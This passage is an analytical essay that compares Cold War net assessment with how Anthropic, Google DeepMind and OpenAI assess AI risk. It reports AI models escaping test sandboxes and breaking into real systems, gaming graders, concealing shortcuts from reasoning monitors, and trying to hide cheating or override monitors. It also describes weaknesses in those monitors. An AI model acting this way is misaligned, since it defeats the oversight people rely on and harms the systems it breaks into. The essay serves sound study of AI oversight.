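McNamara ended the arrangement three years later. The staff had gone to Western Europe to study how the United States might manage a crisis with the Soviet Union, and an American commander there questioned where the allies had placed their troops and how well they could resist an attack. His doubts implied that defending Europe without nuclear weapons would be harder, and probably more expensive, than McNamara was suggesting. James Goodby, who worked on the report, told the National Security Archive that McNamara became "visibly angry" during the briefing and proposed the next day that President Johnson abolish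 the subcommittee. Johnson agreed and had abolished it by early 1965.

McNamara's memorandum to Johnson instead argued that Pentagon offices were already doing the same work better and that the subcommittee's contribution had become marginal. His explanation may be partly true, since the annual reports had become repetitive and Goodby was recalling a meeting from fifty years earlier. But Goodby's guess is also plausible. He thought McNamara resented a separate channel through which the military could send its analysis to the White House. The subcommittee answered to the president, but this did not protect it when Johnson sided with McNamara.

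### From the Council staff to the Pentagon

The Pentagon soon had a narrower replacement, a staff that compared American and Soviet weapons and the science behind them. In 1970 a defense reform panel recommended a broader net assessment group that would report to the defense secretary, Melvin Laird, but he did not act on the recommendation.

President Nixon ordered the creation of such a group in November 1971 and put it on the Council staff, under his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger. Schutte writes that Andrew Marshall drafted the order, but that somebody else added the paragraph on net assessment without telling him. Marshall agreed to lead the group, which had authority to evaluate all intelligence products and to compare American capabilities with those of threatening governments. His first two staff officers came from the Army and the Navy.

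Laird saw the group as another attempt by Kissinger to gather power. He decided that net assessment belonged in his own department, created a director's post there, and deliberately left it vacant. The dispute held up the work for most of 1972, and Kissinger chose to wait until Laird had left office. Marshall had the president's written authority and a desk near the White House, but neither helped much against a defense secretary who did not want anyone else to make the comparison.

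James Schlesinger, Marshall's friend and former RAND colleague, ended the deadlock after becoming defense secretary in July 1973. He pressed Marshall to come to the Pentagon and reached an agreement with Kissinger to move the small staff and its responsibilities there. Marshall started as director of the Office of Net Assessment that October.

Marshall had good reason to care who would read his work. As a consultant to Kissinger, he had studied how intelligence reached Nixon and found that the president had stopped reading the CIA's daily brief. Nixon instead read a summary by the White House Situation Room, which left out nearly two-thirds of the items in the CIA's brief. At the Pentagon, Marshall would have a reader who had asked for his work, and he would be in the department that held most of the information about American forces.

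The drawback was that he now worked for the official in charge of one of the two sides he was comparing. His office had separation from the decision, but not separation by subject or anything like separation from the developer. An AI company's internal risk team is in much the same position. The arrangement lasted more than fifty years, far longer than the subcommittee, probably in part because a secretary who disliked an assessment could leave it unread.

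### Team A and Team B

By the mid-1970s the official estimates of Soviet forces had a poor record. In 1964 the intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 400 to 700 intercontinental missiles by mid-1970, but by then it had 1,371 launchers in operation. Some members of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, thought the estimates of 1974 and 1975 were still too complacent. They wanted outsiders to see the same secret data as the government's estimators, criticize the official estimate and write an alternative.

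William Colby, the director of central intelligence, rejected the idea, but his successor, George Bush, accepted it in 1976. The State Department's *Intelligence and the Experiment in Competitive Analysis* records that Bush wrote back "let her fly!!" when an official asked permission to send the board a draft of the ground rules.

Team A was the usual group of government estimators, who were preparing that year's estimate of Soviet strategic forces. Team B worked alongside them during the summer and fall. It had two technical panels, on missile accuracy and air defenses, and a third panel, on Soviet objectives, that caused most of the controversy. The advisory board had proposed choosing people who were more skeptical of Soviet aims than the official estimators were. The exercise therefore made two changes at once, adding a second team and choosing its members for their opinions, and nobody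 could tell afterward which had produced the difference in the teams' conclusions.

The teams disagreed most about intentions. The official estimate held that the Soviets were striving for forces that would leave them better off than the United States after a nuclear war, but took no position on whether the Soviets thought this was realistic. Team B believed the Soviets might well expect to have enough military superiority within ten years to challenge vital Western interests directly. It also argued that civilian economic needs were unlikely to slow the buildup.

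Later evidence strongly contradicted Team B. The group predicted 500 Soviet Backfire bombers by 1984, but the real number was 235. It expected a mobile missile defense system that never appeared. It also criticized the official view that one mobile missile program would stay small, but the Soviets never deployed any of those missiles. American intelligence had found no sign that the Soviets were developing a new way to detect submarines without using sound, and Team B treated this lack of evidence as ominous. The Soviet leadership had in fact just cut the rate of its military spending and would not raise it for nine years.

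Garthoff, who collected these errors, concludes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms were wrong. He is a severe critic of the exercise and generally kind to the CIA, so his remarks about the team's motives deserve some caution. The bomber and missile counts are harder to dispute. He also concedes that the official estimates of this period tended to overstate the threat, so Team B pushed them further in the direction they already erred.

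Both teams were assigned to study Soviet forces and aims, which was not a net assessment, although judging "superiority" requires a comparison with another country. Team B and others called the Soviet buildup unprecedented. The Soviet Union had added 1,050 long-range missiles and bombers between 1968 and 1972, but the United States had added 1,060 in the five years before that. In 1980 the Americans still had about 9,200 strategic warheads to the Soviets' 6,000. A second review of Soviet data alone could not provide this context, however able the reviewers were.

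According to Garthoff, the competition did little to improve the official judgment. It made some CIA statements about Soviet objectives more equivocal and encouraged the hard-liners in Air Force intelligence. When later estimates of specific weapons moved toward Team B's view, they did so because of new evidence. The exercise ended without a full confrontation between the two views, and Team B's conclusions quickly leaked to the press.

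One badly designed experiment cannot show that competing teams are useless. The intelligence agencies had already been disagreeing in footnotes for decades, with mixed results. During the "missile gap" scare, the Air Force predicted in December 1960 that the Soviet Union could have up to 950 intercontinental missiles by mid-1964. Army and Navy intelligence consistently gave much lower figures and were more nearly correct, since the force leveled off at 209. In 1964, however, even the highest dissenting forecast for 1970 was 900, far below the actual 1,371. Rival estimates help if one of them is close to the truth and readers can find out which. Satellite photographs settled the missile gap dispute in 1961, but they could not show what Soviet leaders hoped to achieve. Competing assessments of AI should likewise be more useful for judging whether a filter can be broken, which a successful jailbreak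 would prove, than for estimating how many criminals will try.

### Closing the office by memo

On 13 March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the "disestablishment" of the Office of Net Assessment. According to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025), he used the memo to reassign the civilian staff, send the military officers back to their services and direct officials to end the office's contracts. He also asked for a plan, due within 30 days, to rebuild the office in line with his priorities.

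A Pentagon spokesman said closing the Office of Net Assessment would focus resources on the most pressing national security problems. A month earlier, Senator Chuck Grassley had questioned whether the office was still necessary and asked for information on the net assessments it had produced since 2007. His request was reasonable, given how few assessments the office was known to have written. Saving money is a weaker explanation for the closure. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025) put the office's cost at $10 million to $20 million a year out of a Pentagon budget of $850 billion, or at most about one dollar in every 42,000. Yang (2025) warned in *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* that the closure would turn the Pentagon toward short-term concerns and raise the risk of misjudging China.

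Defense One's *Former head of 'Pentagon's think tank' joins Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Pentagon restored a smaller version of the office in October 2025. James Baker, who had succeeded Marshall in 2015 and led the office until it closed, joined Anthropic in May 2026 as "strategist-in-residence". His job is to lead analysis of how AI affects American institutions and competition with China, which is a different task from judging whether Anthropic's own safeguards are good enough.

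Marshall's office had depended on the defense secretary's goodwill since Schlesinger brought it to the Pentagon, and one secretary closed it with a memo. The restored office still depends on that goodwill. After the recent closure, its staff may hesitate to write something the secretary will dislike, even if nobody threatens them.

A legal mandate offers some protection. Congress requires the Pentagon to have a separate office to oversee testing of major weapons. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025) reported that Hegseth ordered staff cuts there in May 2025, which he said would save $300 million a year, but that the office stayed open. GAO, Congress's auditing agency, later found that the remaining staff had too much work and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs.

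## Anthropic and Google DeepMind: from capability findings to remaining risk

AI companies write their own risk assessments, and their executives decide what to do about them, much as defense secretaries did with Marshall's. Anthropic used to write one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, but now writes a single report on the risk that remains. Google DeepMind judges remaining risk through a fixed series of steps.

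### From two reports to one

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It set out AI Safety Levels, packages of security and deployment measures that get stricter as models become more capable. Anthropic also promised to "proactively plan for a pause in scaling" in case it could not implement the required measures in time, but later dropped that sentence.

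The second version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, divided the judgment between two reports. In a Capability Report, staff had to make "an affirmative case for why the Capability Threshold is sufficiently far away". If they could not, they had to show in a Safeguards Report that the company's protections met the next level's standard. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer ruled on both. Staff had to answer a yes-or-no question in each report, but they did not have to estimate the danger that would remain if both answers were satisfactory.

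It also became harder to tell whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it replaced the policy with a third version, built around recurring Risk Reports.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a Risk Report to cover capabilities, safeguards and remaining risk for each kind of threat, and to explain whether the benefits justify that risk. Internal experts write the report, colleagues check it for gaps, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it, then send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals'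 models pose much the same danger anyway, the board and the trust must approve the report as well. This rule is sensible because a company under competitive pressure will find that argument very tempting.

Outside review is mandatory only if the model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the published report omits so much that a reader could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic's leaders largely decide whether each condition holds, although the trust can also ask for a review.

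Anthropic gave a competitive reason for the rewrite. Its older policy promised to keep the company's own risk acceptably low whatever others did. Anthropic now argues that if it paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It therefore separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to unilaterally. The blogger thezvi replied in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that this broke promises on which many people had based important decisions. GovAI, an AI governance research group, was more forgiving in its analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It preferred honesty about constraints to commitments the company would not keep, but worried that competitors would use the change as an excuse, and noted that the new reports still rest largely on self-reporting.

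### Stricter safeguards without a capability finding

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the protections required by ASL-3, the third of its safety levels, although it had not established that the model needed them. Anthropic could not rule out, based on its evaluations, that Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It considered that uncertainty sufficient reason to add filters and tighten security.

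This reversed the burden of proof in the usual two-stage process, which calls for stronger safeguards only after testers find a dangerous capability. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI took similar positions over the following three months, according to a 2025 post on the AI Lab Watch blog, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. Until then, the companies had mostly argued that their models lacked capabilities dangerous enough to need strong safeguards.

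The quality of safeguards matters much more once a company relies on them. Shortly before activating ASL-3, Anthropic amended the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with access to the systems that handle model weights. AI Lab Watch guesses that Anthropic could not have met the old standard. It also points out that hackers can often take over an insider's account, so the exclusion may cover many outsiders too.

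A bigger gap became public more than a year later. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the biological filters did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. Contractors are presumably less dangerous than the general public. But for eleven months, anyone who took the activation to mean that the filters covered all use of the model was wrong, and no capability test could have revealed the gap.

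### One Risk Report, from evidence to rating

Anthropic itself disclosed the gap when it published its Risk Report on 14 August 2026. The 186-page report describes the company's models as of 15 July, including Model 2, which Anthropic uses only internally and considers somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. The report covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons.

Misalignment here means processing inside a model that could affect its output and that a fully informed, reasonable person would find unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Anthropic's written principles for the model. The report considers eight ways this could lead to catastrophe, including sabotaged safety research, hidden weaknesses in code that a later model could exploit, and a model copying itself to computers outside the company.

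To get from there to a level of risk, Anthropic multiplies three quantities:

risk = probability of misalignment × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of the harm that goes unprevented

It applies this formula to known misalignment, to unknown misalignment that would show up across many situations, and to unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones, then adds the results. The last factor plays the same role as the share of harm that gets past every protection, so the formula combines capabilities and safeguards. In another post, *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi accepts the formula as an accounting identity but doubts that anybody can measure its terms. Anthropic fills in the terms with words such as "unlikely" and "low".

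Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) then sets out its argument in eight claims. The first is that current models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. In tests, they were bad at reasoning without writing it down, leaving plans out of their written reasoning and disguising their actions. If the claim is right, a misaligned model would probably be detected before it did serious damage. Anthropic concedes that many of the other claims would fail without this one, and it lists the possibility of stronger covert abilities among the report's limitations. However, a model that was good at concealment might also do badly on these tests on purpose.

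Monitoring supplies much of the evidence about harm that was not prevented. One AI monitor reads the reasoning and answers from the most common agent software inside Anthropic. Another reads a quarter of the exchanges in which a coding agent might take a consequential action. Researchers then examine about 50 suspicious sessions a week by hand. The system skips some traffic in ways a model could in principle predict, and there are simple ways to turn it off. A METR employee who attacked it found several further weaknesses, though none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about.

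Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in February. It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it changed the rating because Claude models had broken into real computer systems during a set of cybersecurity tests. The evaluators had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the tests, which left them connected to the internet.

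Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how hard it was to find every case. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. In August, staff gathering material to share with METR discovered a batch of transcripts that the search had missed, which included a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

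Anthropic deserves credit for lowering its confidence. But the incidents also count against one of the report's premises, that the company would notice if a model misbehaved. Nobody found one incident from January for seven months. Thezvi would have called the risk "medium", while admitting that nobody has strictly defined such risk labels.

### Automated research and the outside reviewers

The section on automated research has firmer numbers. A model crosses the automated research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost, or if AI has probably doubled the pace of AI progress. To assess replacement, Anthropic collected technical problems that its staff had already solved and checked how often a model could find the root cause. Model 2 found it 62.8 percent of the time, compared with 54.8 percent for the earlier Mythos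 Preview. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score about 85 percent. Anthropic also accepted that AI was speeding up its work, but not yet by a factor of two.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but disagrees about the early-warning line, which it concludes the models had plausibly already crossed. This matters because, under Anthropic's policy, crossing that line is one of the two conditions for mandatory outside review.

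Readers cannot easily decide who is right. METR saw confidential data for a wider study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. That worry is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public with little means of checking METR's conclusion.

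Other reviewers had less information. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied on the internal report alone for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but did neither. METR's (2026) review of the first Risk Report, from February, had found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic prepared changes in response. So outside review can improve these documents even when the company keeps considerable control over it.

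Timing weakens METR's review of the August report. Its two reviews appeared on 20 October and 5 November, after Anthropic had released its next model, Fable 5.1, on 1 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, the document that accompanies a release, repeats the "low" rating for misalignment and mentions METR tests consistent with Anthropic's view of automated research. It also gives an example of capabilities and safeguards affecting each other. Because Fable 5.1 was better at hacking than its predecessor, Anthropic kept a wider safety margin in its cybersecurity filters and accepted that they would block some harmless requests.

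### Google DeepMind's sequence

Google DeepMind starts from Critical Capability Levels, the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by some foreseeable route. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) introduced the third version of the company's policy. The company first runs early-warning evaluations, which are meant to raise an alert before a model reaches one of these levels. After an alert, the company assesses the inherent risk, applies mitigations, estimates the residual risk and decides whether to accept it.

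This sequence is useful because it separates inherent risk from residual risk. If a new model has the same residual risk as the old one, readers who see both figures can tell whether the new model is equally dangerous or is more dangerous but has better filters. They couldn't tell this from the final rating alone, and it matters because a single jailbreak would do more harm in the second case.

The process is weak because it depends entirely on the first alert. The framework's February 2025 version required a corporate governance body to approve a safety case before general release, but only for a model that had reached a critical level. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer object that the condition should read "assessed as" having reached that level, since a test can miss an ability that the model has.

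Google has also disclosed less than Anthropic about the later steps. When it said in August 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think might have dangerous knowledge of biology, it published almost nothing about the model's safeguards. According to the AI Lab Watch post, it did not even mention using classifiers to block harmful answers. Outsiders could follow Google's reasoning up to the alert but had to trust the company about the steps after it.

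In October 2026, Google described its assessment of a newer model in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Testers gave Argon opportunities to sabotage safety monitoring, and it did not take them. In rare cases during training, however, it had tried to game its own grading. The sabotage result supports relying on monitoring as a mitigation, but the gaming is a reason to treat that result with some caution, because a model that games a grader might also behave well in a test it recognizes.

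### A monitor with less to report

The most useful finding in Google's account came from a mistake in one training run. Developers often let a model reason in writing before it acts, and monitors read this reasoning for signs of trouble. Google meant to penalize a model for taking shortcuts that earned a good grade without properly doing the task, but accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well.

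After the penalty, shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. A monitor that relied on the written reasoning would have missed these unmentioned shortcuts, and the 61 percent drop alone would have made the training look more successful than it was.

The number of problems a monitor reports depends on how often the model misbehaves and how much of that is visible. Training that punishes a model for writing about shortcuts can reduce either, because the model's grade improves equally whether it stops cheating or cheats without saying so. Google cites the episode as a reason for its policy of not penalizing models for what they write in their reasoning.

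Anthropic saw something similar when it deliberately trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek high grades. When researchers told the model they would check for cheating, it often tried to hide the cheating or override the monitor. Anthropic also disclosed in the August report that it had exposed other models' written reasoning to grading pressure, which makes the reassuring results from its monitors harder to interpret.

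A monitor can also look better for ordinary reasons, such as raising fewer false alarms. Anthropic added a second stage to its internal monitoring that cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, which made the alerts far more manageable for the people reading them. But in two of the tests, the second stage also discarded most of the real problems. To tell whether monitoring has improved, assessors need to plant known misbehavior and count how much of it the monitor catches.

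### The November pause

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would hold back new frontier models from general release until its misuse filters improved. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that he wanted to make sure safety and security kept up with the pace of development. Amodei also announced that Anthropic would delay its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. He wrote that no incident had prompted either decision. Smaller-scale research would continue, and as an experiment Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

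In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model to estimate that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The continuing smaller-scale research probably accounts for part of the difference between that estimate and six weeks.

For a comparison of capabilities and safeguards, the two or three days matter more than the six weeks, because safeguards teams that work at their normal speed during the delay gain only two or three days of extra progress before dangerous capabilities arrive. The delay helps much more if Anthropic uses it to move people and computing power into security and alignment, or if other companies follow.

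The hold on releases is a different sort of commitment because it ends when the filters are good enough, not on a set date. This condition is close to what a net assessment would recommend watching, though Anthropic alone judges when it is met. The hold also does little about risks inside the company. Model 2, which was never for sale, is one of the main subjects of the August report's section on misalignment.

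### Whether the frameworks imply too much confidence

Collman and colleagues reviewed five companies' frameworks, using versions from early 2025 or before. They wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligent AI to end in disaster by default. They say companies treat a model's measured abilities as its actual abilities, plan only for dangers they have already thought of, and never put a probability on the remaining risk. They note that NASA often publishes its estimated chance of catastrophic failure and the level of risk at which it would stop. They also believe companies avoid such estimates because honest ones would alarm investors and politicians.

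Some of this no longer applies to Anthropic. The August report has a section on how its main assumptions could be wrong, and one of its eight claims is that its list of threats is sufficient, so critics can at least challenge that assumption. Thezvi does, arguing that ruling out eight foreseeable routes to disaster is little evidence against an unforeseen one. Anthropic also left cyberattacks out of the report's core threats and then raised its misalignment rating because of incidents in cybersecurity tests.

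The complaint about missing numbers still holds. Anthropic's formula multiplies three quantities, but the company gives no figure for any of them, so nobody can check later whether "low" was right. The companies do have reasons to prefer words. Anthropic admits that it cannot specify the right tests in advance, and a made-up probability could inspire more confidence than a word like "low". But a range with stated assumptions would show how unsure the assessors were and make changes between reports meaningful. At present even the thresholds change, since Anthropic revised its definitions for automated research and new biological weapons between the February and August reports.

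The argument about incentives is harder to test. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in its stock market launch on 19 November, the day after a public statement, now with more than 1,000 signatories, had highlighted its risk-taking. A company with that much at stake has a strong reason to prefer "low" to "medium". Yet Anthropic also published the missing filters, the break-ins and the worse rating three months before selling its shares, and held back products eleven days after the sale. A company that only wanted to reassure would not have done this, though its executives could have decided otherwise.

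In one area, Anthropic has set a target precise enough that a failure to meet it would be clear. In February 2026 it promised to develop, by January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological filters at least as good as the combined efforts of the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty program, which pays people for reporting weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. The result shows how well Anthropic can attack its filters, not whether the filters are getting harder to break, which outsiders are better placed to measure.

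## OpenAI: two reports, one advisory group and the Astra decision

OpenAI kept the paired reports that Anthropic gave up, one on a model's capabilities and one on its safeguards. It had adopted them from Anthropic in April 2025, when it rewrote its Preparedness Framework. A year later, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. That summer, the company had to apply the framework to Astra, its first model to reach the framework's highest level.

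### High, Critical and the people who decide

The framework tracks abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research itself). It covers only severe harm, defined as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model reaches the High level if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a High model might automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal.

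A High model needs security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before release. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to sell it. In April 2025 OpenAI had not worked out what those should be, so the framework requires it to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified a standard.

Assessment starts with automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have crossed a threshold. Testers use the strongest settings and a version of the model that almost never refuses, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. They put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from across the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a deeper study, such as a laboratory trial.

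If the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could lead to severe harm and the protections against each, gives evidence of how well those protections work, and assesses the residual risk. The advisory group reads both reports and recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards. It also considers what other companies have released. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that it announces the change, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. The last condition sets a minimum level of protection, but a careless enough rival could lower that minimum a long way.

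OpenAI divides the two reports by subject, but the framework doesn't require different people to write them, and a single group judges both.

On paper, the advisory group is separate from the decision-maker. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk. But OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's chair and members to one-year terms and can decide without consulting the group. The board is a stronger check because it can reverse a decision. The framework does not separate assessment from the developer. Outside testers and experts take part when OpenAI thinks a model warrants it and finds them available.

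The staff below the advisory group have also changed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for both assessing catastrophic risks and designing ways to contain them. OpenAI denied this and said its leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. This divides the work by type of danger rather than having one person judge capabilities and another judge safeguards.

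### Safeguards the company might use

An appendix to the framework lists many possible safeguards against misuse, including training models to refuse, removing dangerous knowledge from them, checking customers' identities and banning repeat offenders. It also suggests ways to test them, such as timing how long staff take to fix a newly discovered jailbreak. But OpenAI warns that these are examples rather than a definitive list of what it will apply to a given launch. It promises to choose an effectiveness threshold for each safeguard it uses, but publishes none in advance.

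The security section is firmer. OpenAI says it "will require" certain practices for High models, including strict limits on access and round-the-clock staff to respond to incidents. But most of these are ordinary good practice at a large technology company, and few come with a measurable standard.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's duty to "sufficiently minimize" risk would fit any level of danger, not just High. Such looseness is common. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 percent. They found that companies tend to commit to "developing" mitigations instead of specifying them in advance. They accept that this may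 be pragmatic while the technology is so uncertain, but it leaves outsiders little to assess before a danger arrives.

### A test that needed safeguards

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The models were trying to cheat on an internal cybersecurity evaluation. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it had "intentionally not enabled" its safeguards for the test. OpenAI's monitoring failed to flag what the models were doing, and they turned out to have also breached a second company.

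Testers normally turn off a model's refusals in a capability test because refusals distort the score. But the company usually runs this test before anybody has assessed how to contain the model, so a powerful model runs in its least restrained form without a containment assessment. The test therefore needs safeguards of its own. Testers can turn off refusals while keeping isolation and monitoring, which mostly do not distort the score.

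OpenAI tested its protections retrospectively and concluded that those on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, the company already had adequate safeguards but had not applied them to its own work. Anthropic's models were also running without their public safeguards when they broke into real systems. Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, told reporters that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing".

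OpenAI's first response was to stop research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then restored them one workload at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model practices tasks and gets graded on the results. OpenAI required stronger isolation for programs that run code written by a model, and engineers rearranged the networks so that breaking into one program would not, by itself, give a model internet access.

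OpenAI made larger changes to its monitoring, which had previously covered what it considered its riskiest work but not every training run or test in which a model used tools. The new system covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading model at the time. Detectors that use little computing power check the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

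The system was still slow given how fast these models work. OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to stop the activity if they couldn't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Even if OpenAI met these targets, a model could continue for an hour after detection.

The company applied its main alignment techniques at more stages of training. It tried to get better at catching unsafe behavior when grading models, trained models to be more honest about their actions and limitations, and required stronger evidence of good behavior before continuing large training runs.

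Even after these changes, OpenAI disclosed another escape in late September and paused training for the second time in three months. Days later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because AI is harder to analyze than an aircraft or a reactor.

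OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out separate protections for research, internal use and public release. The Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI now trains models offline and automatically stops the work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The automatic stop is more important because the 35 seconds begin only after someone has decided to act.

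### From "cannot rule out" to release

Astra arrived while OpenAI was dealing with the consequences of the Hugging Face incident, in which the model played no part. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after a few days of testing, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Without waiting for certainty, OpenAI encrypted the model's weights, monitored every use of Astra as an agent and paused internal work that did not yet meet its stricter security rules.

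OpenAI took 25 days to decide whether Astra was Critical. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model got a perfect score on a test of attacks using known software flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did far better than Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws during the test. Experts then tested it on a well-defended browser and operating system. Astra found new flaws in both and turned them into working attacks, and OpenAI declared it Critical on 1 September.

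In the same announcement, OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. Its main evidence included a set of cyber jailbreak tests in which Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. The share getting past the refusals therefore fell almost fivefold, from 41 percent to 8.5 percent. If a successful jailbreak of Astra could do six times as much damage as one of Sol, the refusals alone would still leave more risk than before, and the filters and monitoring behind them would have to reduce the risk further. OpenAI did not estimate how much more damage Astra could do, so readers cannot complete the comparison.

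The improvement may also look larger than it is. In similar tests described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the jailbreaks came from models that OpenAI had told to break earlier versions of GPT, so the older models were bound to do worse. But half of those jailbreaks came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, which makes it less likely that Astra had merely learned to recognize particular tricks.

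OpenAI released the model broadly on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra, less than four weeks after its first warning. The company extended its internal monitoring to all public use where the model uses tools, and accepted that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. It opened advanced cybersecurity work first to a small group of testers, with a program for defenders to follow.

It is hard to tell whether OpenAI followed its framework's rule to halt until it had specified a Critical standard. The company paused some work, continued smaller experiments under stricter controls, and restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Four days later it published the requirements for a model like Astra: protections that keep malicious users from getting help with serious attacks, and others that quickly detect and contain unauthorized actions by the model. OpenAI may well have had an internal standard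 earlier, but the public learned of the requirements on the same day it learned that Astra had met them.

### When a model recognizes the test

Part of OpenAI's case for release was that Astra behaved better than Sol. In one evaluation, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking problems and planted a way to cheat by attacking nearby systems that were off limits. Sol mounted a substantial attack on those systems in 55.4 percent of the hardest cases, while Astra did so in none. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, its monitor flagged serious misbehavior 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol.

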